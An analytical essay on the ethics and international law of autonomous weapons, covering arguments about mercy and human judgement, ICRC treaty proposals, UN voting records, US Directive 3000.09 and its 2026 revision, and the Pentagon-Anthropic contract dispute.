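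Purves and colleagues allow that a machine might be so much better than human soldiers that an army should use it even though it acts for the wrong reasons or for none. Their objection about reasons does not apply to an ordinary mine, which does not choose whom it kills, but it does apply to an improved mine that spared civilians, because that mine would choose without the right reasons. They accept the odd result that the improved mine faces an objection the ordinary one avoids, even though the improved mine would clearly be preferable overall.

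### Whether the commander has already decided

All these arguments assume that nobody decided to kill the soldier on the path, but many defenders of autonomous weapons say the commander did. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) describes the machines of the near future as systems that "inherit their goals from us". Heller (2023), a professor of international law in Copenhagen, likewise holds that such weapons do not decide anything and only carry out rules people have given them. On this view, the commander who launched the drone supplies the judgement, the respect and the reasons.

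Heller grants that nobody can know in advance every target the weapon will attack, but points out that this has long been true in war. The American CAPTOR mine lies in the sea and releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine. In "reconnaissance by fire", troops shoot into a place where enemies may be hiding, without knowing who is there.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that an anti-submarine mine has far less latitude than software that picks out people from many kinds of data. They also say that a soldier who fires into a treeline understands what it means to kill a person, whoever turns out to be there. They seem right about latitude, but the point about understanding helps their case less, because the commander who launches a drone also understands what it means to kill a person.

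The important question is therefore how much the commander left open. Suppose the order is to attack any tank in the valley before dusk. The reasons for attacking one tank are reasons for attacking them all, and the machine only has to find the tanks. If the order is to attack anyone who behaves like a fighter, the machine has to determine case by case what counts as fighting, and the commander cannot have an opinion about cases nobody has described. The case of the soldier in uniform in an empty valley is closer to that of the tank. A careful commander could perhaps say truthfully that they had decided to kill whoever was carrying ammunition there that afternoon.

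Asaro would not be satisfied, since he wants a human decision in each use of force. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* observes that some deontological arguments support especially strict readings of meaningful human control, and Asaro's may well be one of them. But a barrage of a hundred shells can count as a single use of force resting on one decision, and Asaro would need to explain why a drone's hour-long search cannot count as a single use of force too.

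### Mercy

The reply that the commander has already decided is much weaker against the argument from mercy. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer collected stories from soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not shoot. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, saw a half-dressed man run along the top of a trench. He chose not to shoot, partly because the man was holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, and Walzer does not suggest that shooting him would have broken the rules of war.

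Heyns draws the general lesson from soldiers like Orwell that humans are capable of depravity but also of "grace and compassion". If armies replace them with machines that always meet the legal minimum but never exceed it, they may eliminate the worst conduct but will also lose the best. The commander cannot make up for this in advance, because such mercy depends on seeing a particular person at a particular moment. It also clearly matters to the victim, whose life it may save.

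The argument about mercy does not count against every use of an autonomous weapon, however. A howitzer crew twenty kilometres away cannot see the people it fires at, so an army that replaces howitzers with autonomous drones loses little mercy. It loses more if the drones replace snipers, or pilots who watch their targets on video.

How much it loses is unclear, because nobody knows how often soldiers hold their fire in this way, and their restraint does not always save the target. Robert Graves, another of Walzer's cases, saw a German soldier bathing and disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German.

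Engineers could program a drone to show similar mercy by sparing anyone who is undressed or asleep, and the effect for the person spared would be the same. But an enemy who learned of the rule would exploit it by undressing. Nobody could have exploited Orwell's mercy in this way, because nobody could have predicted it. A commander might also object that an enemy who escapes today may kill one of their own soldiers tomorrow, which is a fair objection to Orwell too. Mercy is therefore a reason to leave some killing to humans, but the pressures on an army could outweigh it.

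### What killing by system does to the people in it

Renic and Schwarz turn from the people whom armies kill to those who do the killing. They take their framework from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who identified three processes by which ordinary people come to take part in massacres. In authorisation, a superior approves an act, so people stop asking whether it is right. Routinisation divides the work into small technical tasks, leaving few occasions for moral questions to arise. Dehumanisation reduces the victims to items, and Kelman thought it also made the perpetrators less than independent agents.

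Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons encourage all three. The computer's apparent superiority replaces the officer's order. Programmers, commanders and operators each do part of the work. The software can represent a person only as a pattern of data that does or does not match. Renic and Schwarz trace the same tendencies through British operations in the Boer War, American body counts in Vietnam and the American drone programme, about which Barack Obama later said that the machinery had started to become too easy. They also discuss genocides, but deny that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to them.

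Unlike the others, this argument is partly a prediction about how people will behave, so evidence could support or refute it. The historical cases show that organised killing can wear down restraint. But no machine chose the targets by itself in any of them, so they do not show that taking people away from the trigger makes matters worse. It might even help in one respect, because fewer people would be at the trigger to become callous. Renic and Schwarz would answer that people still write the target profiles and decide when to launch, and that their restraint matters more once nobody below them can refuse.

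*Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) develops the argument with the idea of "moral deskilling", the loss of moral skills that people no longer practise. The idea is plausible, and an army could study it by comparing how officers with and without such systems handle hard cases.

Heller objects that critics of every sort compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and feels no rage. Real soldiers are frightened and biased, and Heller expects machines eventually to obey IHL better than they do. Schwarz and Renic deny that their case depends on good soldiers. They say the law of war was made for flawed human beings and works by addressing people who can understand what they are doing. The exchange ended with Heller's *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). Heller's description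 of real soldiers weakens the argument from mercy, because the freedom that allowed Orwell to hold his fire comes with fear and anger. It has less force against the argument about systems, because Vietnam's body counts are also an example of human failure.

### When a person approves each target

Now suppose the drone has found the soldier on the path but cannot fire, and an officer has to approve the strike from a list. If all that matters is that a human decides, the killing is no longer objectionable. The relation that Sparrow says is missing is also restored, at least formally, because the officer decides about this soldier and could refuse.

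Asaro saw the difficulty with this as early as 2012, when he imagined a poorly trained person at a screen who has to verify a stream of targets and press a button for each. Such a person "may be no better than an automaton". He therefore adds that the person must be trained, have enough information and time to deliberate, and be accountable for the result. His argument thus also applies to decision-support systems whenever human approval is a formality, and he considers it unethical to design a system that makes it one.

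The objection about right reasons applies less clearly. An officer who approves a strike because the software recommended it has a reason about the software, not the soldier. Yet officers have always acted on the word of scouts, and nobody thinks this makes them like sociopaths. Whether the objection holds probably depends on whether the officer knows what the recommendation is based on. The objection from rules applies again if the software also uses a fixed limit on acceptable civilian deaths, because that limit is a moral judgement applied before the officer sees the list. An officer watching a live picture has more to respond to with mercy than one given a name and a score.

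Renic and Schwarz's argument applies fully to decision support, because it is about people working inside a system. In 2025 they cited an account of targeting work in which operators authorise up to 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. In Tank's interview *Elke Schwarz*, Schwarz says that the software Israel has used to find targets in Gaza does not amount to autonomous weapons but still marginalises human agency and erodes restraint. Kelman's three processes depend on people continuing to take part, so an officer who approves such targets all day may be more exposed to them than one who launches a single autonomous drone.

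## The case for binding rules on human control

The law of war binds even governments that reject every argument about dignity and mercy. The ICRC, Human Rights Watch, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and a large group of states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, therefore rest much of their case for a treaty on duties that this law already gives commanders. They argue that someone who launches an autonomous weapon often cannot carry out those duties, and that states need binding rules to limit such weapons to situations where the user can.

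### Duties about a particular attack

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the fullest statement of the argument. The ICRC argues that people have to apply the rules on a state's behalf, because a state is an abstraction and cannot check who is inside a building. The rule on precautions is expressly addressed to people. The ICRC accepts that machines may do technical tasks, but holds that a person must determine whether the attack is lawful and whether the machine's work is good enough to rely on, and remains accountable for both judgements.

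Suppose the army hunting the rocket launcher sends an autonomous drone to search the district around the town for six hours and attack any launcher it finds. The drone's target profile is so good that it never mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher. But the commander does not know where the launcher will be when the drone finds it. A strike in an empty field would harm no civilians, one beside the house would kill four, and one beside a full school might kill dozens. The military advantage may also change during the six hours. The commander therefore cannot judge in advance whether a strike would be proportionate, and cannot call it off when a bus pulls up unless somebody is watching and has a working link to the drone.

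The ICRC does not conclude that every such attack is unlawful. It says the commander must assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and period, and allow for any reasonably foreseeable change. A careful officer could probably make this assessment for twenty minutes over a bare ridge, but nobody could make it for six hours over an inhabited district. The ICRC derives specific limits on targets, area, time and surroundings from this general duty.

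Much depends on what counts as one "attack". If the whole six-hour flight is a single attack, the commander could weigh the total civilian harm against the total military advantage, and the advantage from other strikes might offset one terrible strike. The ICRC instead treats each time the weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. It admits that views differ. Ten Western states and the United States hold that attackers should measure military advantage over an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong to one bounded operation, such as several drones destroying the radars of a single air-defence system, but not for other strikes. Its position seems right, because otherwise a commander could excuse a doubtful strike by keeping the drone in the air longer.

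The ICRC also says a commander cannot use the weapon's speed as an excuse. If another available weapon would leave time to warn civilians or stop the strike, the rule on precautions may require the commander to use it instead. But this duty covers only what is feasible, and an army whose radio links are jammed may be able to say it had no alternative.

### Prohibitions and regulations

Supporters of a treaty mostly want a "two-tier" instrument, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC would prohibit weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, because using one is like firing blind. It would also prohibit weapons designed or used to target people. For all others, it proposes these limits:

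- the weapon may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars;
- the user must limit how long it operates, over what area and how many times it can strike;
- nobody may use it where civilians or civilian objects are present;
- a person must be able to supervise it and switch it off in time, as far as this is feasible, and otherwise it must destroy or disable itself.

Phalanx, when used on the open sea, would satisfy all of these. According to the ICRC, armed forces already use most autonomous weapons in roughly this way, against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with a supervisor who can intervene. Mines are the main exception. A treaty like this would therefore prohibit little of what armed forces do now, but it would limit what many are planning.

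The ban on unpredictable weapons is the hardest to apply. GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, distinguishes systems that stop learning before deployment from systems that keep learning in the field. A legal review cannot cover a weapon that keeps learning, because it may behave differently after the review. But engineers often cannot fully explain why even a fixed image-recognition system classified a vehicle as it did. A strict reading of the ICRC's test might therefore prohibit most weapons that use machine learning. The ICRC asks only for "a reasonable degree of certainty" about effects, which leaves negotiators to decide how much certainty is reasonable.

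Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots support the same structure, and so do many governments, though they disagree about what to prohibit. The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026) reports that Germany would prohibit systems that cannot comply with IHL, while France would prohibit those that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Using a weapon that cannot comply with IHL is already unlawful, so Germany's proposed prohibition adds little beyond clarity.

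The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) made a similar complaint about the draft the group was discussing in August 2026. It noted that the draft did not ban weapons that target people and no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature, as earlier versions had. The ICRC proposed wording on both points so that the text would not "merely restate" existing law, but still supported the draft as a basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), also supported negotiating from the draft and said that improvements could wait until states were negotiating.

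The ICRC argues that a treaty is needed even if existing law already implies many of these limits, because states disagree about which limits follow and each state reviews the legality of its own weapons. It also acknowledges that some of its proposals go beyond present law. None of the proposals would regulate decision-support software, which the ICRC's definition leaves out, so an officer who uses it to approve a target every 45 seconds would be under the same rules as today.

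### Weapons triggered by people

The ICRC's main reason for banning anti-personnel autonomous weapons is that a person's legal status can change within seconds and often depends on what the person intends. Soldiers have no single agreed way to signal surrender. Belgium and France, for example, take a white flag to mean surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to talk. On a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it. Wounded soldiers may lie still, wave their arms in pain or crawl towards the enemy for medical help, and the law protects them in each case.

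Judging whether a civilian may be attacked is just as difficult. A camera would record the same movements whether a civilian was stealing weapons from a military base for profit or taking them to help the enemy. The law protects the civilian from attack in the first case, but in the second that protection lapses for as long as the act lasts.

The ICRC adds that if an army releases large numbers of these weapons knowing they cannot recognise surrender or injury, it may break the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

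The ICRC's argument that only humans can reliably judge the context of an act may weaken if sensors and software become better at recognising surrender. Its argument about timing is more durable, because a user who makes the judgement when activating a weapon cannot know the status of the people it will later encounter. Better sensors would not change this unless the law allowed the machine's classification to replace the user's.

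The proposed ban would cover any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people. That would forbid some attacks that are now lawful, such as the drone strike on a lone uniformed soldier in an empty valley. The ICRC says only that it is "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which using such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations. Its ban is therefore partly a precaution against what might happen once the weapons exist. An army that bought them for empty valleys might use them in towns, and police forces might acquire them, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could get them too, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

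The ICRC's closest precedent is the landmine, a crude autonomous weapon. In 1996 states tightened the CCW's rules on mines by requiring measures such as fencing, monitoring and time limits. Most of them soon decided that this did not protect civilians enough. In 1997 they completely banned mines that a person sets off, but anti-vehicle mines remained legal.

The line between people and objects has the odd consequence that an autonomous drone could kill four soldiers inside a tank but not the same four walking beside it. The ICRC's reason is that a tank stays a military object whoever is in it, while the status of people on foot can change at any moment. But an attempt to surrender may be even harder to detect with a sensor when it comes from a crew inside a tank than from soldiers on foot. The only protection the ICRC's proposals offer that crew is a supervisor who may be able to stop the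 strike.

### The bus that goes back into service

Under Additional Protocol I, an object can become a military target through its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is military by nature. A hill may qualify through its location, a bridge because enemy troops are about to cross it, and a hotel because soldiers are sleeping there. The hill, bridge and hotel can become civilian again when the troops move on.

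The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry soldiers and then returns to ordinary service. If a commander activates a weapon to target that bus while the soldiers are aboard, and the weapon finds it after they have left, the weapon will kill civilian passengers. It will have identified the right bus, but the bus's use will have changed, and its appearance may not show this.

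A rule limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature would avoid most such cases, but not all, because even a tank is a lawful target only if destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time. The rule would have a real military drawback. Soldiers often travel in pickups and vans, and an army facing them would need a person to choose each vehicle to attack. But the ICRC points out that trucks used by soldiers look like trucks used by fleeing civilians, so the rule would require a human choice where a mistake is most likely.

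### Public conscience and public opinion

Campaigners also appeal to the Martens clause. They argue that no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons and that most people recoil from machines that kill, so using them offends the dictates of public conscience. A critic can answer that IHL already applies in full to these weapons, so the clause has no gap to fill. The ICRC's legal paper sets the clause aside and argues from the ordinary rules on attacks, which is probably safer. Public conscience may work better as a reason for making new law, and the preamble of the 1997 mine treaty cites it for that purpose.

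Campaigners long relied on a 2018 poll that Ipsos conducted for them, in which 61% of respondents across 26 countries opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. The poll predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the spread of everyday AI, either of which may have changed people's minds.

In a newer, more detailed study, *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people online in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a seven-point scale. Three uses were non-lethal, such as recommending safe evacuation routes. The three lethal uses were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and operating a defence system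 that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

The fully autonomous lethal system received the least support in every country, including China and the United States. Support was lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones, and it fell as automation increased. But the best predictor of support for military AI overall was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views on the use of force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for the fully autonomous system. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw greater risks in AI supported its military use more, perhaps because they thought their country needed it to stay safe.

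These results support campaigners' claim that autonomous killing troubles people most. They do not show that most people want to ban it, because a use can rank last of six and still be acceptable to many. The question about "enemy units" did not separate soldiers from tanks, so the answers cannot support the ICRC's distinction between them. The sample leaves out Ukraine, Russia, Israel and India, where people might answer very differently. Respondents were more willing to let AI propose targets for air strikes, so the appeal to public conscience is a weaker argument against decision-support software.

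### Counting the states in favour

Supporters of binding rules quote several figures for how many states agree with them, and each counts something different. In the broadest count, 130 countries had expressed support for a legally binding instrument by August 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). Some of these countries must be outside the CCW, which has only 128 parties. Supporting a treaty in principle also does not commit a state to a particular text.

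A smaller group of states says it is ready to negotiate on the basis of the Group of Governmental Experts' text. In September 2025 the group included 39 CCW parties, among them France and Germany but not Britain. By November, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) had submitted a paper on behalf of 42 states, including Austria and Mexico. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70 states in the group, 66 of them CCW parties.

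That last number matters because Article 8 of the CCW offers a way around the consensus rule. As Stop Killer Robots explains, if a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree to a written proposal, the UN Secretary-General must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. There are nominally enough states for a majority, but some that are ready to negotiate on the text may still be unwilling to start without the United States and Russia.

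UN votes produce the highest figures. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The counts below come from the United Nations for 2023, Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* for 2024 and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* for 2025, and Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* for 2026.

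| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A UN report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the CCW text, with a view to future negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiation of rules on autonomous weapons |

The request became more demanding while the total hardly moved, which is some evidence of firmer support. But voting in favour does not amount to supporting a binding treaty. The 2025 resolution only "noted" the Secretary-General's calls for one, and in 2026 the ICRC described the 163 states as calling for "an instrument", which need not be binding. The opponents have also changed. The United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained in 2023, but in 2026 it voted against, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China abstained both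 times. Small changes in the total mean little, because it also depends on which delegations vote. In 2023 the full Assembly recorded 152 votes in favour, 12 fewer than its committee, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

At the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries favoured binding rules on a fairly short timetable, but the parties did not reach consensus, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. They agreed only to spend two years developing an instrument and left open whether it would be binding. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted this outcome.

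### Would a treaty work without the main military powers?

States that want a treaty may have to choose between a weak one that the United States and Russia would accept and a stronger one that they would not join. Critics say the stronger one would have little effect, because it would bind only the countries least likely to misuse the weapons.

The mine ban is the best evidence that a weapons treaty can work without the major military powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, yet the ICRC reports a vast fall in the number of mine victims since 1997. Some of that fall must be due to mine clearance and to wars ending rather than to the treaty. The ban has also proved fragile. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave it because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, probably from the same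 governments.

The ICRC thinks bans work best when states adopt them before anyone has fielded the weapon, as they did with certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995. No army then has to give up something it depends on. It may still be early enough to do this for autonomous weapons that target people. Experts say there is no evidence yet that fully autonomous lethal weapons are in use, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, though Stop Killer Robots says autonomous weapons have already reached the battlefield in Ukraine. But these weapons are harder to give up than blinding lasers were, because a drone that can find soldiers after the enemy has jammed its radio link is extremely useful.

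Inspection would be difficult too. GIGA notes that an attack drone tracks a person with much the same software as a drone that delivers medicine, so inspectors could not count autonomous weapons as they count missiles. But states ban blinding lasers without inspections, and most of the law of war depends on training, weapons reviews and prosecution. Rules that bind only some countries can also influence what manufacturers build. The Lieber Institute notes that the European Defence Fund already makes meaningful human control over lethal decisions a condition of its grants, although European programmes rely heavily on American technology.

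Another objection is that any definition will soon be out of date. GIGA warns that autonomy is a matter of degree, so a treaty could easily cover too much or too little. Older treaties dealt with this problem by describing what a weapon does. The 1907 convention on naval mines, for example, required certain mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them, a rule that would make sense for a drone today. The two-tier structure also helps, because a treaty can use a broad definition to regulate weapons and narrower tests to decide which ones to prohibit.

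The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions is a more awkward precedent for binding rules. It exempts munitions that contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition can detect and engage a single target object. States treated a sensor that selects its own target as a safeguard for civilians, because the alternative was to scatter bomblets over an area. The ICRC can reply that the exemption concerns objects, not people, and that it also requires each submunition to be able to self-destruct and self-deactivate. Both conditions resemble limits the ICRC now proposes for autonomous weapons.

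## The case for human judgement without new binding rules

Most governments that oppose a new treaty agree with its supporters that people must be accountable for attacks. But they hold that IHL already sets the rules commanders must follow, and that each state can work out how its own weapons and officers will comply. The United States has published the most about how it does this, so its policy best shows how much national rules can achieve.

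### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), keeps the 2012 standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. What is appropriate can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. For example, a captain defending a ship with Phalanx may need to do less during the attack than an officer who sends a drone over a town.

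The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. A missile fired at one column of tanks on a road is semi-autonomous, while a drone set to attack any tank in the valley is autonomous.

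Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, must all approve a weapon before formal development. They have to verify that the design allows for human judgement and takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. A second approval is needed before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research and engineering on the panel, and the officials check test results, the operators' training and a full legal review. If engineers later change the algorithms, or commanders want to use the weapon in a substantially different setting, it may need both approvals again.

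Under the directive, testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for further input. For the drone that hunts a rocket launcher over an inhabited district for six hours, this would mean staying inside the district and stopping after six hours. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intended six hours over a town would not break this rule. Whether the attack was lawful would depend on IHL.

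Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems, such as Phalanx, that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only attacks on objects, so an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets needs the review unless the deputy secretary of defence waives it for "urgent military need". The standard of human judgement still applies after a waiver, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the department must now notify Congress of any waiver.

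When the department reissued the directive in 2023, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new version kept the old one's ambiguities and allowed sales abroad, which would end the United States' exclusive control of the weapons. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which seems to leave out Maven and similar software. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should change to cover software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike.

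### Why American officials avoid the word "control"

*Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States working paper for the Group of Governmental Experts, states that the key issue is whether machines help to carry out what commanders and operators intend. On this view, human judgement means deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require anyone to steer it by hand.

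The distinction is useful because drafters who think only about who presses the button could write a rule that allows an officer to click through a list of names but forbids a captain to switch on Phalanx in empty sea.

The word "appropriate" sets no minimum level of human judgement. According to the Congressional Research Service, a person can meet the standard by assessing the surroundings and deciding to launch a weapon that then operates autonomously. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes a stricter standard, under which commanders and operators must be able to understand the system, and to intervene and override it when necessary. But the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that no operator supervises, and senior officials can approve them. The public cannot see how those officials have applied the word "appropriate", because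 they have not confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

American diplomats have defended the same position in Geneva. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, they objected in 2025 to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in the Group's draft, arguing that it was a new term that IHL does not require and that states interpret differently. They also opposed combining judgment and control in a single standard. The Lieber Institute reports that in March 2026 they refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Good faith is a lenient test, because an officer can be honest and still know almost nothing about the target. Six months later, the United States nevertheless joined the consensus on a non-binding set of elements that refers to both control and human judgement.

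### The rewrite ordered in 2026

Since a directive is only departmental policy, an administration can change it without a vote in Congress. Pressure to do so began on 9 January with an AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now also calls itself. According to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth used the strategy to call for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI, and planned to use AI agents for tasks up to "kill chain execution". GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the strategy also created a board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Directive 3000.09 is non-statutory. On its face, the board's power seems broad enough to be used against weapons reviews,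 but it is unclear whether anyone intends to use it that way.

In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg saw the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that fast-moving wars and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems. The chapter is a forecast and does not authorise any weapon. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That promise is stricter than the directive, which permits weapons with no human in the loop.

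On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Trump wanted the update to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The published memorandum requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not use the phrase "human judgment", but the updated directive could still include it.

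The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No new directive appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is still the only public text. By law Hegseth must notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days and explain it. Congress may also intervene in the rewriting. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate's draft defence bill would regulate autonomous weapons and that a less detailed House version sets out what the Pentagon should consider in its update, but the Senate's rules may not be in the final bill.

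Meanwhile, the department is organising to use more of these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth ordered officials to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

Some evidence suggests that the department does not always follow its own guidance. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the responsible AI principles the department set out in a 2021 memo. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously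 once it was in use. The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, and most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. It also did not test compliance with Directive 3000.09, which is more binding than a memo. Still, its findings are a reason not to assume that people follow written policy. A defender of national rules could point out that a national auditor found the problem. Few weapons treaties give outside inspectors that kind of access to projects still in development.

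### The dispute with AI companies

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic, which had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, tried to set a stricter limit than the Pentagon's. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Anthropic refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not object to fully autonomous weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence, but said that current AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

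On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. A district court issued a preliminary injunction for Anthropic in March, but in April an appeals court ruled against the company on a request for a stay. By October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. In his June memorandum, Trump also told agencies to prevent companies from blocking or degrading AI systems the armed forces rely on, and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly violate the policy.

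The government reasonably argues that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how an army fights. But a promise to use AI lawfully protects people only as far as the law does, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has not legislated on the department's use of AI models. The dispute was also about future weapons, since no frontier model is publicly known to be inside an autonomous weapon today. Anthropic's limit would not have stopped the use of AI for decision support. Hiebert cites press reports that American forces used Claude, through Maven, to help plan strikes on Iran within hours of the designation.

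### Russia and Turkey on existing law

Russia, unlike the United States, accepts the word "control". At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Russian delegate called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But he said the "specific forms and methods of such control should be left up to states". He argued that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that nobody had given convincing reasons for further restrictions or prohibitions.

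Almost everyone agrees with him on the first point. The second does not follow, because a rule can apply fully and still leave people unsure what it requires. IHL obliges a commander to take feasible precautions, but it is unclear whether that rules out sending a drone over a town for six hours. If Russia and Austria are free to answer differently, both can claim to exercise human control while their weapons operate under quite different limits. Austria's delegate warned at the same meeting of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

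Many governments also doubt Russia's good faith because of its conduct in Ukraine. Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat who said in a 2023 UN debate that many delegations put human control first, but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". However, Russia's record is a weak argument for a treaty, because a government that ignores the existing law on attacks might well ignore a new protocol too.

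Turkey, which exports armed drones to many countries, makes a narrower and more legalistic case. As the Group prepared to adopt the set of elements in September 2026, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL. The delegate added that they should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. In Turkey's view, a weapon may perform autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised beforehand, and the text should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument.

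Few treaty supporters demand constant direct control. The ICRC's proposals would allow an unsupervised weapon in some conditions, provided it can destroy or disable itself. Turkey's more important reservation is about the word "must", which the set of elements uses for several duties, including legal reviews. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, and its delegate said these duties bind each state only as far as its own obligations go. Turkey accepted the text without conceding that the duties are settled customary law.

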